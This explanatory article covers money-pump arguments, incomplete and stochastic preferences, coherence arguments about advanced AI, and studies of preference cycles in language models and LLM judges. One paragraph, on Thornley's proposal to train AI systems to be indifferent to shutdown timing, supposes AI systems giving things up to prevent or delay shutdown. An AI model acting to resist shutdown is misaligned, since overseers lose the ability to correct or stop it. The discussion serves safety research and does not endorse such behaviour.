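Gustafsson replies that the four steps don't depend on what she expects to do. He thinks her certainty about a later choice would weaken the argument only if it were irrational for her to choose differently. But when she makes that choice, she has no preference between the two tours, and he holds that only the options she still has should count.

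### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects that last assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*. He proposes that agents with incomplete preferences, including artificial agents, can avoid such losses by following a rule of never choosing an option they consider strictly worse than one they have already turned down.

In Chang's pump, the customer who has turned down P+ for Rome will not then accept P, so she ends up with P+ or Rome. The rule also protects her against the four offers in the table. If she has turned down Rome, she will not pay a dollar extra for it, and if she has refused to pay $1 for Paris, she will not pay $2. Because she knows this about herself, she can safely refuse the first offer, and she ends up with Rome or Paris at the ordinary price.

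The rule is close to resolute choice but less demanding. A resolute Mr. S. has to refuse a job he prefers at that moment, whereas the customer only has to choose in a particular way between tours she cannot rank.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which offers are coming, and can work backward from the last one. In the tour example, suppose she has turned down P+ and must choose between P and R. The rule forbids P, so it could conflict with her preferences only if she strictly preferred P to R. But she also prefers P+ to P, so by transitivity she would prefer P+ to R. Both remaining tours would then be worse than P+, and with foresight she would not have turned P+ down.

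The proof depends on transitivity. Suppose somebody prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. She may turn down A for a later choice between B and C, because she doesn't consider C worse than A. The rule then forbids B, which is worse than A, and leaves her with C, although she prefers B to C. So the rule works as a defence of incomplete preferences, but is a much weaker defence of intransitive strict preferences.

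### What the rule costs

Following the rule makes present choices depend on past options. If two customers have the same preferences and each is choosing between Rome and plain Paris, the one who turned down P+ must take Rome, while the one who was never offered it may take either. Gustafsson would say that the first customer is treating P+ like a sunk cost.

To block Gustafsson's argument, Thornley's side must say that breaking the rule is irrational, or reject one of the other steps. If rationality merely permits the customer to follow the rule, then choosing P after turning down P+ is not irrational, and Gustafsson's four steps still imply that the first swap is. This affects only whether she counts as rational, since a customer who follows the rule keeps her dollar either way.

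The rule also works only if the customer can foresee her options. Suppose she turned down both P+ and R+ because she was waiting for a tour of Tokyo, which then unexpectedly sold out. If only plain Paris and plain Rome are left, the rule forbids both. Thornley's proof excludes such cases by assuming that she knows all the offers in advance, but a real customer would need some way to make exceptions.

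She must also decide what counts as turning something down. Suppose she holds P, and the agency would exchange it for R and then R for P+. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps P, although she could have had P+. The rule doesn't help her if it covers only direct offers, because nobody offered her P+ directly. She has to apply it to everything she could have reached, which means comparing whole series of choices.

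Over time, the rule also prevents her from making choices that her preferences allow. Once she has turned down P+, she can no longer choose P over R, just as if she preferred R. After enough refusals she may behave like someone with complete preferences, although a new customer with the same tastes could still pick either tour.

Incomplete preferences raise another problem that no rule about trading removes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that sufficiently rich incomplete preferences cannot satisfy two plausible principles together. Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, holds that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third should not change which one a person prefers. Negative Dominance holds that a person who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

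An example with apples and oranges shows the conflict. A man has two rankings. In one an apple is worth 1 and an orange 2, and in the other an apple is worth 2 and an orange 1. He can toss a coin:

| Result | Change in apples | Change in oranges | Value in first ranking | Value in second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3 | −2 | −1 | +4 |
| Tails | −2 | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

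His two rankings differ on whether heads is better than leaving his fruit alone, and on whether tails is, so he prefers neither result to leaving it alone. But both rankings give the toss a positive average value, so on the standard treatment, which satisfies Independence, he prefers to toss the coin. He therefore prefers a gamble to the status quo without preferring any of its possible results to the status quo, which someone with complete preferences never has to do.

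### Whether random choosers lose money

How often the package-tour customer loses money depends on where the randomness in her choices comes from. Her violation of strong stochastic transitivity (SST) might lead one to expect that she loses money more easily than someone who satisfies it, but that alone does not settle how often she loses. The figures here are illustrative calculations, not experimental results. They assume that she starts with P+, receives each offer once, does not look ahead, and swaps whenever she would choose the new tour over the one she holds.

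Suppose that the values of Paris and Rome vary as in the earlier normal model, with a bonus worth 0.01 standard deviations, and that she forms a fresh valuation at each offer. She swaps P+ for Rome with probability 0.496, and then swaps Rome for plain Paris (P) with probability 0.5. She therefore makes both swaps in 24.8 per cent of runs (0.496 × 0.5). She loses a dollar in each of those runs, so her average loss is about 25 cents per run.

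If the same valuation lasts through both offers, she never loses the dollar this way. She gives up P+ only if she values Rome more that day, and then she won't trade Rome for Paris. Her choice frequencies on separate occasions are the same whether or not the valuation lasts through both offers, so they violate SST by the same amount.

A customer who follows Luce's rule and chooses P+ over P with probability 0.99 does satisfy SST. She swaps P+ for Rome only 1 per cent of the time, so she ends up with P by way of Rome in 0.5 per cent of runs. But she also swaps P+ directly for P 1 per cent of the time, which the other customer never does.

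That low rate of loss comes from how heavily the Luce chooser weighs the dollar. If the values of P+, P and R all vary independently, as in Thurstone's Case V, a customer can satisfy SST and lose far more:

| Customer | Satisfies SST | Ends with P by way of Rome | Takes P for P+ directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying values, fresh at each offer | No | 24.8% | Never |
| Varying values, same for both offers | No | Never | Never |
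| Luce's rule, with p(P+,P) = 0.99 | Yes | 0.5% | 1% |
| Independent values, fresh at each offer | Yes | 24.8% | 49.6% |

Satisfying SST is therefore no protection against losing money, and violating it does not guarantee a loss.

Violations of weak stochastic transitivity are closer to the original money pump. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each, independently each time, and the fee for each swap is too small to affect his choices. Starting from C, he makes all three paid swaps with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30 per cent. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because all his choice probabilities are 1/2, but he still makes all three swaps with probability 1/8.

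The trader also has to know which way the preferences tend to run. If he offers the swaps in the opposite direction, the first person completes them in only 1/27 of runs. A trader who picks a direction at random succeeds in 1/6 of runs, which is not much better than his 1/8 against the coin-tosser.

How long a mood lasts also matters. The professor who ranks meeting places by distance likewise has a 2/3 probability of preferring each place to the next in a cycle, but she never completes the three swaps if all the offers come on one day.

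### Indifference, indecision or error

Whether ending up with P is a loss depends on what the random choices reflect. A customer who does not care about the dollar has lost nothing she wanted. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) offers tests for three explanations of random choice, and each test checks for a definite preference behind the choice frequencies.

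A person's choices pass the test for indifference if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that the person sometimes chooses an option exactly when it is among the best on the menu. One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples has the same frequencies as the package tours (1/2, 1/2 and 1), and it fails the test because the customer would have to be indifferent between Rome and each Paris tour, yet prefer one Paris tour to the other. They say it is much more reasonable to regard such a person as indecisive.

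Their test for indecision allows incomplete rankings. It requires that a person sometimes choose an option if and only if she strictly prefers nothing else on the menu to it. She counts as indifferent between two options only if they compare in the same way with every other option. She always chooses P+ over Paris but does not always choose it over Rome, so the test finds a gap in her ranking between Paris and Rome.

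Both tests use only which options a person ever chooses, not how often she chooses them. The Luce customer therefore counts as indifferent among all three tours, because she occasionally picks P over P+. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn against taking such a result at face value. Someone who chooses x over y 99 per cent of the time more plausibly prefers x and sometimes makes a mistake or has a change of mood. Passing a test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct.

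The third test is for experimentation, in which a person occasionally tries an option that she ranks lower. This test does use the order of the frequencies, so it ranks P+ above the other two tours for the Luce customer. On that interpretation, she does lose something when she ends up with P.

None of these tests can distinguish a customer with a stable gap from one whose values vary. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the usual additive random utility models and Tversky's elimination by aspects all pass the test for indecision. But the difference matters to a customer who wants to follow Thornley's rule. With a stable gap, she can refuse P after giving up P+ without acting against any preference. If her values vary, she may strictly prefer P to Rome by the time she is offered it, and the rule would still require her to refuse.

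*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that random fluctuation around complete preferences does not fully explain people's choices, because these also change systematically with how the options are presented. A travel agency could exploit this. If showing pictures of the Colosseum when it offered Rome and of the Louvre when it offered Paris raised the chance of each swap to 80 per cent, the customer would lose her dollar in 64 per cent of runs instead of 24.8 per cent.

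## Coherence arguments about artificial agents, from 2008

Researchers began to use the money-pump argument to predict how artificially intelligent machines would behave. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. For example, he expected a system able to improve itself to come to represent its goals as a utility function and try to act like a rational economic agent.

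His reason, in the version published as Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is that an agent that does not behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. His simplest case is a circular preference. In the retelling in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

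The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital, an online reference site. He argues that if no consistent ranking describes an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy, which is one that does strictly worse than another available strategy. Capable agents would avoid such strategies, so we should expect them to act as if they maximised expected utility. If that is right, we know something about future AI systems without knowing how anyone will build them.

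### From cycles to a forecast

The argument combines four claims:

1. A trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences.
2. An agent that a trader can exploit is irrational.
3. An agent that avoids exploitation satisfies the other axioms of expected utility theory as well as transitivity.
4. Trained AI systems will come close to this standard.

The 2020 money pump supports the first claim even for agents that look ahead. Philosophers still dispute the second claim, but a forecaster doesn't need it, because a forecast is about whether a system will keep losing money, whatever we call the loss.

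Gustafsson can show that a preference is irrational by describing a merely possible series of offers, but a forecast that training will remove cyclic preferences depends on the offers a system actually receives. Training corrects only the losses that occur in training. If nobody offers the system trades that exploit its cycle, the cycle causes no losses for training to correct.

The claim about the other axioms also needs its own argument, because an agent can have transitive preferences without maximising expected utility. For example, a system that ranks gambles only by their worst possible result prefers $10 for certain to a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise $9. It scores every gamble with a single number, so its preferences contain no cycle for a trader to exploit. But if each prospect is instead offered on a coin toss that otherwise pays nothing, the worst result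 is nothing in both cases, and the system is indifferent between them. That violates Independence, so its choices don't maximise expected utility for any utility function over the results. Gustafsson also gives money pumps against such agents, but they assume completeness.

### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley quotes several writers who claim that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or throws resources away. Some of them credit this claim to a family of theorems. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists.

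The best-known candidate is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's preferences over lotteries fit maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, Independence and continuity. Continuity roughly means that no result is so good or bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The theorem takes the agent's probabilities as given, whereas Savage's theorem constructs them from the agent's preferences. As Thornley's essay points out, neither theorem concerns dominated strategies or exploitation. They imply that an agent which does not maximise expected utility violates some axiom. Showing that the agent also loses something requires a successful money pump against violations of that axiom.

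Thornley holds that no money-pump argument shows that preferences must be complete. A customer who refuses any tour worse than one she has already turned down keeps her dollar, although no single utility function fits her preferences. If he is right, she is a counterexample to the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or waste resources.

Defenders reply that the argument never depended on von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million to save one patient in one ward but refuses to spend $200,000 each to save five patients in another. It could save five patients instead of one by moving the million. A hospital that can't save any more lives by moving money between patients acts as if it put a single price on a life, although nobody assumed at the start that it had one.

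This is a real result about avoiding waste, and it does not use the disputed axioms. But it assumes an agent that wants to save as many lives as possible and counts every life equally. If the hospital could not compare the patients in the two wards, moving the money would not clearly be a gain. The example shows how an agent with a definite aim should choose its means, but not whether its aims must be complete.

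### Whether incomplete preferences tend to become complete

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has defended completeness in another way. In 2019, he modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can veto any change. In 2023, he and David Lorell argued that such a committee would have a reason to give up its vetoes.

The man with two rankings of apples and oranges can illustrate this. One offer is worth −1 on his first ranking and +4 on his second, and another offer is worth +4 and −1. Because each ranking has a veto, he refuses both. Now suppose he knows in advance that he will receive one of the two offers, with equal chances. He has four possible plans:

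| Plan | Average on first ranking | Average on second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the −1, +4 offer | −0.5 | +2 |
| Accept only the +4, −1 offer | +2 | −0.5 |
| Accept whichever comes | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Both committee members rank accepting whichever offer comes above refusing both, so they would agree in advance to bind themselves to accepting. Once bound, the man acts like someone who adds the two rankings together and so has complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences tend to become complete in agents that can make such commitments.

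Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also from 2023, gives Thornley formal support. Petersen stated a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proved that an agent following it does not pursue dominated strategies. He also argued that an agent can follow the rule without behaving as if its preferences were complete.

The two positions are closer than they look. An agent that avoids dominated plans cannot refuse both offers, and each of the other plans is best under some weighting of the two rankings. Accepting only the −1, +4 offer, for example, is best if the first ranking has less than a fifth of the weight. So within one problem that he foresees, the man acts like an expected utility maximiser of some kind. The gaps in his preferences can remain, though, because he can use different weights in the next problem unless he foresees that one too and commits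 himself to a plan for both.

Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have deliberately incomplete preferences. A system would have no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times, but would have ordinary preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time. This is meant to keep the system from giving anything up to prevent or delay its shutdown. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, this property might not last.

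### Whether AI systems would avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the forecast. Riley Harris, summarising the paper, breaks the forecast into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. Bales rejects all three, but he thinks we can learn something about how to model advanced AI from how the argument fails.

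A capable system may not remove every weakness a trader could exploit, because checking all its preferences against one another takes computation, and a quick rule like the one Tversky studied usually does little harm. A system that seldom meets a clever trader might do better to keep such a rule and turn down suspicious offers.

However, cycles can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting them, as the taxi rides do. A program with cyclic preferences among three file formats would keep converting its files until it ran out of computing time, and its developers would notice and correct it. The pressure to remove a cycle therefore depends on how often ordinary tasks trigger it. A cycle that appears only in an unusual series of trades could survive a lot of training.

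Predicting what an expected utility maximiser will do is harder still, because its behaviour depends on its utility function. If that function could be anything, we learn little from knowing that the system has one.

### Coherence without goals

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that showing a system maximises some utility function does not show that it has goals in the ordinary sense. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

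A robot that only twitches maximises utility perfectly if its utility function gives a value of 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to every other course of events. An apparent loss can likewise be consistent with maximising utility if the agent values the events that led to it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly away and pays again to come home. The airline claims to have money-pumped her, but she isn't worried because she wanted the trip.

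Mr. S. could use the same excuse. Broome's answer to it relies on what it is rational to care about, so it doesn't help us predict a machine that may have been trained to care about anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the related point that the arguments apply only to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences. To learn anything from coherence, we need some independent evidence of what the system cares about.

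Fernandez considers Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to ask how briefly the utility function can be described. A description of the twitching robot's function is as long as a list of its twitches, so the function predicts nothing new. A chess program's function, which gives a high value to winning, has a description far shorter than a list of its moves and helps to predict its play in new positions. This is a good account of what makes a system goal-directed, but coherence alone does not guarantee a short description.

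Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Shah in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure on agents. An agent that cares about certain results and finds that its choices work against one another has a reason to make them consistent, and as it does so, it will tend to pursue those results more effectively. Shah can accept this, since he denied only that coherence by itself implies goals. How strongly this pressure acts on AI systems is an empirical question.

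### Cycles in the choices of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such coherence in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had the models choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and showed each pair in both orders.

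They then drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how likely each model's choices were to form a cycle. The probability fell sharply as models got larger, and was below 1 per cent in the largest, which date from 2024. Choosing at random would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time.

A model with a low rate of cycles could still be money-pumped. Most random sets contain outcomes of very different value, whereas Tversky found cycles by using gambles that differed only slightly. Suppose a model ranks the 500 outcomes from best to worst, except that it always prefers an outcome to the one ranked just above it. Only three neighbours in a row then form a cycle, which makes 498 cycles among the 20.7 million possible sets of three, or about one in 42,000. Every outcome belongs to at least one of these cycles, so a trader could start pumping the model from any of them.

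Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value lotteries as expected utility theory requires, and found that larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most just over 60 per cent of the time. Their answers to pairwise questions are therefore an imperfect guide even to their other answers. The pairwise questions also didn't involve paying for a swap, so a trader might not be able to exploit a cycle among the answers.

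### What the fitted utility model assumes

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They used a version of Thurstone's random utility model, in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and its own spread σ(x), and the values of different outcomes vary independently:

p(x,y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Whenever x has the higher average value, the formula makes p(x,y) greater than one half. It therefore builds in weak stochastic transitivity (WST). If someone fitted it to the choices of Mr. S., it would still give his three jobs average values that do not run in a circle.

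The formula also builds in moderate stochastic transitivity (MST), because it is a case of the moderate utility model, with the square root as the distance between two outcomes. It doesn't build in strong stochastic transitivity (SST), as an example shows. Let x, y and z have averages of 3, 1 and 0, and spreads of 1, 1 and 10:

| Pair | Difference in average | Combined spread | Probability of choosing the first |
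|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| y and z | 1 | 10.05 | 0.54 |
| x and z | 3 | 10.05 | 0.62 |

Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) would require the probability of choosing x over z to be at least 0.92. The model violates SST because the value of z varies so much. If the values of all the options varied equally, as in Thurstone's Case V, the model would satisfy SST.

The evidence that a language model has a ranking is how well the fitted values predict choices left out of the fit. The values alone are not evidence, because the procedure always produces a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report that this predictive accuracy rises with model size. But accuracy can be high even when choices between neighbouring outcomes create cycles. In the example with 500 outcomes, a simple ranking gets only 499 of 124,750 pairs wrong, or 0.4 per cent.

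When some models had no clear preference between two outcomes, they chose whichever was labelled "A", and others chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, which turns this pattern into a probability of one half for each outcome. They argue that the pattern is how models express indifference in a forced choice, and averaging did improve the fit. But a trader who writes the offers could always put the swap under the favoured letter.

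### One ranking, several, or none

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity (SST) in seven language models with freely available weights. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four prompts.

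In nearly all cases, SST failed by more than would be expected by chance if each item had one fixed score and choices depended on the difference between scores. This also held in separate analyses of each prompt and order. The average shortfall from what SST requires exceeded the chance level by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities.

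Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy SST. That is true if the random parts are independent and vary equally, but not in general. The package-tour customer whose values rise and fall together is a counterexample. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted need not satisfy SST either, so failures of SST do not conflict with the *Utility Engineering* results. But some choices did cycle. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

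Chawla and colleagues proposed that a model contains several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. They described each ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as Luce's rule, and added some random guessing. In most cases, this mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did.

In the city task, the best-fitting mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B has one dominant ranking that places Denver 41st and two others that place it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest American city. SST failed in 13.8 per cent of sets of three cities that included Denver, compared with 5.7 per cent of all sets. The different rankings here probably reflect confusion about Denver's size rather than competing values.

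Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the idea of several rankings more directly. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness, which makes 21 pairs of principles. They presented every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model made 12 complete sets of choices. They read each choice probability from the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next output, which avoids the sampling errors that complicate experiments with people.

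| Model | WST | All choices at least 90% consistent with one ranking | Some mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

If coin tosses settled all 21 comparisons, only about one set in 400 would yield a ranking, so getting a ranking from 36 of 60 sets shows a good deal of structure. But reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

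The low count for mixtures is a problem for Chawla and colleagues' explanation, because their model is itself a mixture of rankings. Only 13 of the 60 sets fit any mixture of rankings. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups tested different AI models. Wasson and colleagues also took each answer before the model could reason, while some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned first.

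Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. Four of the five models now satisfied WST and fitted a mixture of rankings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the separate sets had fitted a mixture. Averaging can create order from cycles that run in opposite directions:

| | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
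| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

The averages satisfy strong stochastic transitivity (SST), even though both sets contain cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over orders of presentation, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles. A user who asks a question once gets an answer to one wording in one order, without this averaging.

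Models tend to do better on economic questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports high transitivity in choices among risky investments, but finds that economically irrelevant features also affect the choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the prompts for the independence and continuity tests tell the model to act as a money-maximising agent, so passing these tests partly shows that it can follow an instruction. The transitivity test may not include such guidance.

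### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, usually by comparing two answers at a time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in such judgements of long answers to questions. GPT-4o's judgements violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3 per cent. These rates exclude sets of three answers in which one beats both others, because such sets cannot contain a cycle. They are not directly comparable with the figure of under 1 per cent in *Utility Engineering*, which counts all sets of three.

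Some cycles in LLM judges' preferences come from the order in which the answers are shown. A judge that always picks the first answer it sees will choose A when shown A and B, B when shown B and C, and C when shown C and A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that this bias is a key factor, and that showing each pair in both orders reduces cycles more than choosing the order at random, at least for stronger judges. Rewording the prompt helps less. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that six prompt templates had brought only limited improvement, and proposes cleaning the judges' training data instead.

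Cycles matter here because many rankings come from comparing each model with one fixed baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With B as the baseline, A ranks above C because A beats B and C loses to it, even though the judge prefers C to A when comparing them directly. Xu and colleagues found that rankings change with the baseline. They recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results. These rankings agreed better with human judgements and do not depend on a baseline. But the method gives each contestant a single score, so it produces a ranking even when the judge's preferences are cyclic.
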